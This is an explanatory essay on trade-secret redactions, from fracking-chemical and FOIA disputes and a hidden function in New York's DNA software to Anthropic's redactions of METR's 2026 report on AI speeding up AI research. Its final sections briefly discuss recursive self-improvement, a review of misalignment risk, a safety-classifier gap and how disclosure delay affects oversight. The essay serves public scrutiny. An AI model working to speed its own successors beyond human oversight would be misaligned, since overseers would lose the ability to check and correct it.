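Wyoming was among the states that required companies to disclose fracking chemicals. From 2010, companies had to give the full list to the state's Oil and Gas Conservation Commission, but could ask its supervisor to keep ingredients from the public. Four environmental and civic groups requested the names of the withheld ingredients. The supervisor refused because he accepted the companies' argument that competitors could use the names to reverse-engineer the products. The groups sued over 38 of the trade secret requests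 he had approved, and Halliburton, an oilfield services company, joined the case to defend the secrecy.

In *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil & Gas Conservation Commission* (2014), the trial judge asked only whether the commission's supervisor had acted reasonably in withholding information as trade secrets, and ruled that he had. The Wyoming Supreme Court unanimously sent the case back. It held that under the state's public records law, the trial judge had to decide independently, on evidence, whether each item was a trade secret, and the supervisor and Halliburton had to prove that it was. The justices noted that the record consisted largely of companies' requests, "the truth of which cannot be tested in a meaningful way".

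The court also chose a narrower definition of a trade secret than the one used in theft cases. The information must be a secret and commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device for making or processing goods, must result from innovation or substantial effort, and must relate directly to production. The court reasoned that the broader definitions exist to prevent unfair competition between businesses, not to decide what the public may know about its government. The same mismatch arises when an AI transparency law borrows its test from trade secret lawsuits.

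The narrower definition would exclude the invented sabotage test's result, 14 in 2,000. It might also exclude the fortieth step, because that step is part of testing the product, not making it. The developer would need another exemption. Wyoming has one for confidential commercial information, but the justices didn't consider whether it covered the chemicals, because the supervisor hadn't relied on it.

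The justices did not decide whether the name of a single ingredient can be a trade secret. Both sides had experts on whether a rival could work out a formula from the names of its ingredients, and the trial judge would have to hear them. The case therefore doesn't count as a failed claim, but it shows that a claim can pass a lenient review without anyone proving it true. That matters to the choice of who carries the burden of proof, which Hattingh left open.

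### Business secrets in government files

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its fourth exemption lets the agency withhold trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential "commercial or financial information" that it obtained from someone outside the government. If the requester sues, the agency has to show that the exemption applies.

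The US Supreme Court made it easier for agencies to withhold business information in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual shops received through the food stamp programme. For decades, many courts had let agencies withhold such information only if disclosure would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court left open whether the promise is necessary.

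A company that wants its files kept from the public therefore no longer has to prove that a competitor would gain much from them. It mostly has to show that it keeps them private, which is the easiest part of the trade secret definition for a careful company to meet. Claims should fail less often under this test than under the full definition.

Secrecy claims still fail sometimes. The journalist Will Evans and the Center for Investigative Reporting asked the Department of Labor for reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. The department told the contractors about the request, released the reports of those that didn't object, and withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 that did. A judge then asked the department to pick six objectors as test cases. Five took part, including the security company Allied Universal and the logistics company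 DHL.

All five lost in the district court in 2023 and again in the Ninth Circuit in 2025 (*Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*). Allied Universal had argued that it sells hours of guards' time, so the number of guards it employs reveals how much it can sell. The appeals court thought the connection too indirect, because the reports left out the guards' wages, schedules and places of work. It held that information is commercial if a company makes it to be bought and sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit, and that headcounts alone met neither test.

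The government let the ruling stand, and it became final on December 29, 2025, according to *Ninth Circuit Decision On EEO-1 Reports Is In* (Mitchell, 2026). Evans had made his original request in 2019, and in February 2026 the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) released the five companies' reports and then another 16,771 from the remaining objectors.

The court made one legal ruling about one type of report, and the rest of the objectors lost their protection as a result, so this shouldn't be counted as thousands of failed claims. The court didn't find that the numbers were public knowledge or decide whether they were confidential. Still, the department chose the test cases and presumably picked strong ones, so losing them is more damaging to the objectors than losing cases their opponents had chosen.

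AI developers would probably do better than the contractors. The Ninth Circuit's examples of commercial information, taken from earlier cases, include documentation of a product's "health and safety experience". The results of a model's safety tests seem to fit that description. If a developer gave them to a federal agency in confidence and otherwise kept them private, the agency could probably withhold them under *Argus Leader* even if no rival could use them.

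### The US government's AI testing framework

A recent request for AI records looked likely to test this exemption. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration completed a voluntary framework under which developers disclose information about new models and the government reviews them before release. The administration did not publish the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it on August 7 and soon sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

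The first response to Protect Democracy's request was 132 pages long and revealed almost nothing. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows page after page of grey boxes. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records, including the framework's text and the terms the government gave AI companies for taking part in a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

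On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it and three other agencies had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would withhold every page. An index gave the legal ground for withholding each record. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the government withheld the seven-page framework under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5. Those cover classified information, information that another statute protects, and privileged material such as internal deliberations and legal advice.

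The government did not invoke Exemption 4 for the framework, so it did not withhold the text on the basis of anyone's business information. Its refusal to publish the framework is therefore not evidence that developers exaggerate their trade secrets. The exemption could still be used for other records in the set, and the terms for AI companies would be a natural candidate. But even a reader who overcame every commercial objection could face other objections, which a court would have to test in quite different ways.

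Requests like this are also slow. The federal backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

### A DNA program opened to outside experts

The clearest example of a serious problem behind a secrecy claim comes from forensic software, the same kind of program as in *State v. Pickett*. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse samples containing several people's DNA. ProPublica reported that the office used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and 2017, and for years successfully opposed defence lawyers' requests to examine the source code.

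FST calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the sample, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The program calculates a ratio at each of fifteen places in the genome and multiplies them together. If one place gives a ratio of 0.1, for example, leaving it out makes the final ratio ten times higher, and so more incriminating.

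In July 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, became the first judge to order the laboratory to show the code to the defence. The defendant, Kevin Johnson, was charged with possessing two guns. FST had produced a ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other, according to ProPublica. Caproni's protective order barred the defence from sharing or discussing the code.

The defence experts, among them Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. At each place in the genome, the function added up the frequencies of the observed DNA variants. If the total reached 97 percent in any of four reference populations, the function dropped that place from the calculation, even if the data there favoured the suspect. The laboratory had changed the program in 2011, soon after it began using the program on cases, without telling the state commission that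 had approved it. An official later said that the commission didn't need to be told because the change didn't affect the program's methodology.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues tested that statement in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* by running FST with the function switched on and off. They used the 439 mixed samples from the laboratory's own validation study, whose contributors were known. The function dropped data from 104 of them, or 23.7 percent. In 36 of 1,245 comparisons between a sample and a true contributor, the function moved the strength of the evidence to a different verbal category, such as from "strong" to "moderate".

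They then compared each of 40 affected samples with 700 people who had not contributed to it. Overall, the function pushed the results towards implicating the wrong person. It changed a correct exclusion into a false match in five of the 28,000 comparisons, but did the opposite in four others. The function therefore distorted the strength of evidence more than it increased the number of false matches. The paper's authors included Adams and two lawyers from public defence organisations, who had a side in the dispute, but they said they found no evidence that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants. They attributed the function to a sloppy fix for an earlier problem.

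Confidential access was enough to find the function but not to measure its effects publicly. Caproni lifted her order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, and ProPublica published the code, which Matthews and colleagues then used. The laboratory still defended FST but didn't oppose the release. Route Fifty's *Federal judge unseals New York crime lab's software for analyzing DNA evidence* (2017) reports that the laboratory's general counsel told the judge the redactions in the experts' statements had made misunderstandings of the code worse. Redactions can hurt the side that asked for them, because critics have to guess what is missing.

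FST belonged to a public laboratory, which had less to fear from competitors than an AI developer does and had phased the program out by the time of the release. A company with a current product would probably have fought disclosure harder, and might have had a better case.

### How far these records apply to AI

Almost none of the secrecy claims that the EPA challenged before 2016 held up. This is the most striking result but the least useful for estimating how often AI redactions would fail, because officials chose suspicious claims to challenge. Lawsuits have a similar bias. The plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta* and the defence in the FST case had particular reasons to want the hidden material, but for most hidden material nobody has such a strong reason to seek it. The EPA's reviews since 2016 are better evidence because the law requires the agency to review ordinary claims as well.

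Withdrawn secrecy claims are hard to interpret. A company may give up a claim because it was bluffing, but also because the product has failed, a competitor has worked out the secret, or defending the claim would cost more than the information is worth. An AI developer that restored a redacted passage after a challenge might have decided that a six-month-old training detail no longer mattered.

AI redactions may well fail more often than the EPA's 39 percent. Chemical companies have to substantiate most claims and know that an official may check them, which should discourage the weakest ones. AI developers usually face no such requirement or check. They also redact prose, and a blacked-out paragraph can mix a valuable method with results that no rival could use. A reviewer who applied the legal test strictly would probably reject part of many such redactions, as in the invented sabotage test.

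Other differences favour the developers. A chemist can buy a competitor's product and analyse it, while a customer who uses an AI model sees very little of how the developer trained or tested it. An AI method may also be easier to copy once somebody describes it, because a rival may be able to run a better test within days of reading one sentence about it, without the factory it might need to produce a chemical. More of what developers hide could therefore have the value that the law requires. Their secrets probably don't last as long, though, since staff move between companies and techniques spread, so the ten-year limit for chemicals would be far too long.

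The failure rate also depends on the standard the reviewer applies. Two reviewers of the same report could honestly publish very different rates if only one accepted commercial sensitivity as a reason for redaction.

Some of these differences would raise the failure rate for AI claims and others would lower it, and nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. The chemical record makes it hard to believe that nearly all AI redactions would survive a strict review, but it doesn't show that most are bogus. A better estimate would need a random sample of redactions from several developers, and a reviewer who could read the full text, knew what rivals already do, and published a reason for each decision.

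Even a good estimate of how often secrecy claims fail would not measure how much harm the secrecy does. A registry could contain hundreds of unjustified claims about harmless ingredients. The laboratory's refusal to show FST's code hid a single function, but it did so for five years while prosecutors relied on the results. Readers lose little if developers mostly redact trivial details without good reason. They could lose much more from a few redactions that hide the evidence for a claim that a model is safe, even if every one protects a genuine trade secret.

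## What readers could not check in the 2026 reports on Anthropic

The best evidence of what readers lose through redactions comes from the risk report Anthropic published in August 2026 and METR's November 5 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR saw the private version of the risk report and a lot of internal data, and it described some of what the public did not see. Outsiders can therefore compare, at a few points, what Anthropic published with what it knew.

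### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the development of better AI. If models do much of the work of building their successors, each generation could arrive sooner than the last, a process called recursive self-improvement.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

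METR called its access unprecedented. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR lists measurements from the main stages of training, scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. But Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

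### The estimate

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, roughly those with clear instructions and a checkable result. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

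The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that scores on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends heavily on how the analysis is done. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier numbers may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The benchmarks are also becoming less useful, because the newest models score close to the maximum on many of them.

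METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

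Most people will have seen only the headline. The news agency AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That summary is fair, but it omits how much of the evidence was missing.

### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. "Majority" is METR's judgement about the important evidence, not a count of pages or figures, so readers can't convert it into a percentage.

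METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Algorithmic progress means getting better results from the same amount of computing. A bottleneck is a part of the work that stays slow while AI speeds up the rest, for example because every experiment has to wait for chips.

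With this list, a reader can sort METR's conclusions by how much of the support is public.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What the reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The interval, the alternative estimates and the scores of released models | Scores for unreleased models |
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast overall | Whether this fits the benchmark result | The intermediate measures and the estimates of algorithmic progress |
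| AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration | Very little, since METR gives no breakdown by stage of training | METR's reading of internal data and interviews |
| Faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration | Very little | Anthropic's internal figures on computing |
| METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Almost nothing | The analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts |

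The first conclusion is fairly well supported. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 with an earlier model. He thinks that, from the released models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was an unusual jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores for unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, and the public has those scores only because Anthropic gave METR access.

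The conclusions lower in the table matter more for predicting what happens next, and they are the ones readers can't reconstruct. The acceleration might fade if it came from a one-off improvement in data, but it could continue or grow if it comes from AI doing research and there is no obvious obstacle. Public benchmark scores look much the same in both cases.

Readers' need to trust METR matters more because the hidden evidence was hard to interpret. METR says that much of it had multiple plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain. Other specialists might well have read the same figures differently. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but he hasn't seen the hidden evidence either.

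METR disclosed several things that help readers decide how far to trust it. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also said that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It reported that Anthropic had planned to let it check how the company divides its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, but dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact.

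The formal rights in an agreement are a poor guide to how much a company will remove. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of a shorter review of another part of the August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, while the November team had gone through training data and forecasts and so had seen much more that Anthropic would want to keep from rivals. Deeper access probably means more redactions, even when the evaluator has better terms.

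### A factor of two in the August risk report

The 186-page August report covered February to July 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests.

According to the public version, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, and AI had made research significantly faster. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

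The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR also used the private figures to calculate the speed-up implied by one leading indicator, and got 1.97. METR thought that describing the speed-up as roughly two would have been more informative to readers than describing it as less than two.

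METR's view is hard to disagree with, because nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.03. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5 percent, while METR's later interval for the benchmark index ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the conditions in the version that took effect in July. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

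In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what they call the early warning threshold. A reader of the public report would naturally have concluded that Anthropic was below this threshold, while someone who read the private report would have concluded that it might be above.

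Anthropic can reasonably defend its wording, since "not yet by a factor of 2" matched its central estimate. There is also more than one way to define the factor. On METR's later figures, with the old pace set at 1, the new pace is 1.9. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 gain, it contributed about 0.7, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. On this rough arithmetic, Anthropic is moving nearly twice as fast as it used to, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. Benzinga's summary of the public report uses the comparison with the pace without AI, while the first condition of the threshold uses something close to the comparison with the old pace.

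The defence is weaker against the word "expect" in the policy, because a company whose indicator stands at 1.97 might well expect to pass 2 within months. Whether Anthropic expected that depends on its forecasts, which METR's table lists among the evidence METR could not describe. Readers therefore can't check one of the two ways to meet the first condition.

Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment and did not see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The company's position is still defensible from the public evidence, because the estimate that includes all developers is only 1.4 and METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If it was, the pace that Anthropic has to double is higher than METR's baseline. The redacted measures might help settle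 this.

Trade secrecy can't easily explain the difference between the two versions. Rivals could do very little with knowing that Anthropic thought it might have doubled its pace rather than nearly doubled it. But a company doesn't have to give a reason for wording its public text differently if it blacks nothing out. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith would probably cover the August wording.

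### The exchange with the House of Commons

On November 27, the MP Liam Byrne wrote to Pip White, who leads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland. Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for METR's complete report by December 4 or an explanation of each redaction, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*.

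On the day of the deadline, Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the redacted information. White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and considered them serious, but that the redacted information was confidential, "highly commercially sensitive" and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that the refusal made it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

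The letter gives one reason for all the redactions and does not discuss them individually. It also never uses the words "trade secret", which Anthropic did not need because its agreement with METR covers anything non-public. But the choice of words affects what anyone can dispute. A trade secret claim can fail, for example if rivals already know the information, while a claim of commercial sensitivity is nearly impossible to refute because it mostly describes how the company feels about the information.

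Some of the missing material would probably meet the legal test for a trade secret. Details of where AI had sped up Anthropic's research and where work remained slow have obvious economic value, because they would show a rival where to put its own effort. A single figure for the overall rate of algorithmic progress is less likely to qualify. A competitor might use that figure to judge how far behind it is, but could not build anything with it.

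Byrne replied the same day and narrowed his request to a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure" to a committee doing essential scrutiny. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

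His second request is much harder to refuse than the first. Anthropic's stated reason is that the details could help other developers, and a committee of MPs does not develop AI. To refuse again, Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak or publish the report, or that the committee does not need the evidence.

### What legislators could compel

Byrne's letters are requests, but the rules of the House of Commons let committees like his send for "persons, papers and records". A committee can turn a request into a formal order and report anyone who defies it to the whole House, which can find that person in contempt.

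In practice the penalties are weak. The Commons last fined someone in 1666 and has not imprisoned anyone since 1880. Its powers also don't extend outside the UK. White works for Anthropic in Britain, so the committee could summon her to answer questions, but the unredacted report is probably in California, held by people the committee can't summon.

The Commons once got around this problem with an American technology company. In 2018 its Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee wanted internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed. The founder of Six4Three, a small company suing Facebook, had copies with him on a business trip to London. Parliamentary officials escorted him to the House and warned him of the consequences of refusing, and he handed the documents over. The committee published about 250 pages of them that December.

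Anthropic could cite the same episode as a reason for caution. A committee can agree to keep evidence confidential, but British courts do not oversee what Parliament does with its papers, so the company would have to trust the committee to do so.

The US Congress could do more, because both Anthropic and METR are in the United States. A congressional committee can subpoena documents and testimony for a legitimate legislative purpose. It could easily find one here, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Neither trade secrecy nor a confidentiality agreement entitles an organization to ignore a congressional subpoena, so a committee could also demand the full report from METR. Committees often negotiate over who may read sensitive material and how.

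Defying a congressional subpoena is a crime that carries up to a year in prison, though the full House or Senate has to refer the case and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena. In 2016 the Senate did this against Backpage, a classified ads website that had refused to produce documents about how it screened ads. A federal judge ordered the site to comply, and in January 2017 a Senate subcommittee published a report that drew on Backpage's internal records.

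Mowshowitz supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. As of early December 2026, no committee appears to have done so. A committee's chair or majority usually decides whether to issue a subpoena, so the decision depends on politics as much as on law.

Legislators could use a subpoena to seek information that METR's report doesn't contain, such as the forecasts themselves, the analysis behind the August wording, or the figures on how Anthropic divides its computing power, which METR never got to check. They couldn't use it to make Anthropic restore a paragraph to a published document, but a committee can publish what it receives. Most legislators would also need specialists to interpret the numbers.

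### Anthropic's defence

No law required Anthropic to give METR eleven weeks of access, and Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. Anthropic also voluntarily let METR publish a conclusion that led to bad headlines and, three weeks later, a demand from Parliament. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he gave the company credit and thought the redactions acceptable if they were necessary to get the report at all.

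The August risk report also included unflattering news that Anthropic could have withheld. For example, according to ai.rud.is, it disclosed that one of Anthropic's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been sceptical of these reports and was wrong, but his praise depends on Anthropic not silently omitting the worst.

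Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions is better than commercial interest alone. Amodei has been asking the industry to slow down since September. If the redacted details show how to make AI research faster, publishing them would help every competitor speed up, which METR's report gives people reason to worry about. But commercial interest would justify the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which reason mattered more to the company.

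If a company that allows outside assessments gets letters from Parliament, other companies may decide not to allow them. This is a real concern, but it supports making such assessments compulsory at least as much as it supports leaving Anthropic alone.

None of this explains why the public risk report could not have given the factor as roughly two. The argument that disclosure would help competitors is convincing against publication, but it does not apply to sharing the text with a reader who will keep it confidential.

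### Harms on the record

The clearest harm so far came from the August wording. For nearly twelve weeks, from August 14 to November 5, the public statement about an important threshold was more definite than what Anthropic's staff had written in private. At the pace METR estimated, Anthropic's models improved in that time by about as much as they used to in five months. Readers found out only because METR had seen the private version and Anthropic let METR describe the difference. The harm was limited because METR agreed that the models posed a low risk.

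In its February report, Anthropic based its view that the risk from automated research was very low partly on a survey of its staff. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR thought the survey provided little evidence anyway, because the sample was small and people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the published evidence alone, but accepted it because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

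The summary of the survey miscounted one answer. This is a small mistake, but readers who see only a summary can't find mistakes like it. They could have guessed that the survey was weak evidence, but not that the summary was inaccurate. Checking the evidence exposed the error, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it in the public version.

Specialists outside the company also seem to have misjudged the pace. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Redactions were only part of the reason, since AI progress is difficult to forecast with any amount of data. Still, people who advise governments lacked internal Anthropic data that would have changed their view of the pace.

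Anthropic is also on record as refusing to give the Commons committee evidence about a risk that the company itself calls serious. As of December 5, the committee has not received the evidence. It is too early to say whether the refusal has made any decision worse.

### Harms that people fear

Many of the critics' worries go beyond this evidence. Nothing public suggests that the redacted material contradicts METR's conclusions, or that Anthropic removed it to avoid embarrassment. METR saw the material and stands by its report. Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion and then agreed with it in a letter to Parliament, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to hide the finding.

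A more plausible fear is that METR has misread evidence that nobody else can examine. Its own remark about multiple interpretations makes this a real possibility, and the error could go in either direction. A second team with the same access could check METR's reading. Other readers could too if the details were released more widely after a year or so, when they may have lost most of their value to rivals, but Anthropic does not appear to have promised such a release.

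Cotra's longer-term worry is that safety standards can't develop without open evidence, and the question of what counts as a doubling of research speed is a good example. Anthropic, METR and Cotra each describe the company's position relative to this threshold a little differently. Without the underlying measures, other researchers can't work out whose method is best or apply it to another developer.

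The most serious fear is about delay. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, the time between an internal advance and its disclosure determines whether oversight happens. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Bottlenecks could slow progress well before then, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, along with other evidence, so the public can't judge how likely a slowdown is.
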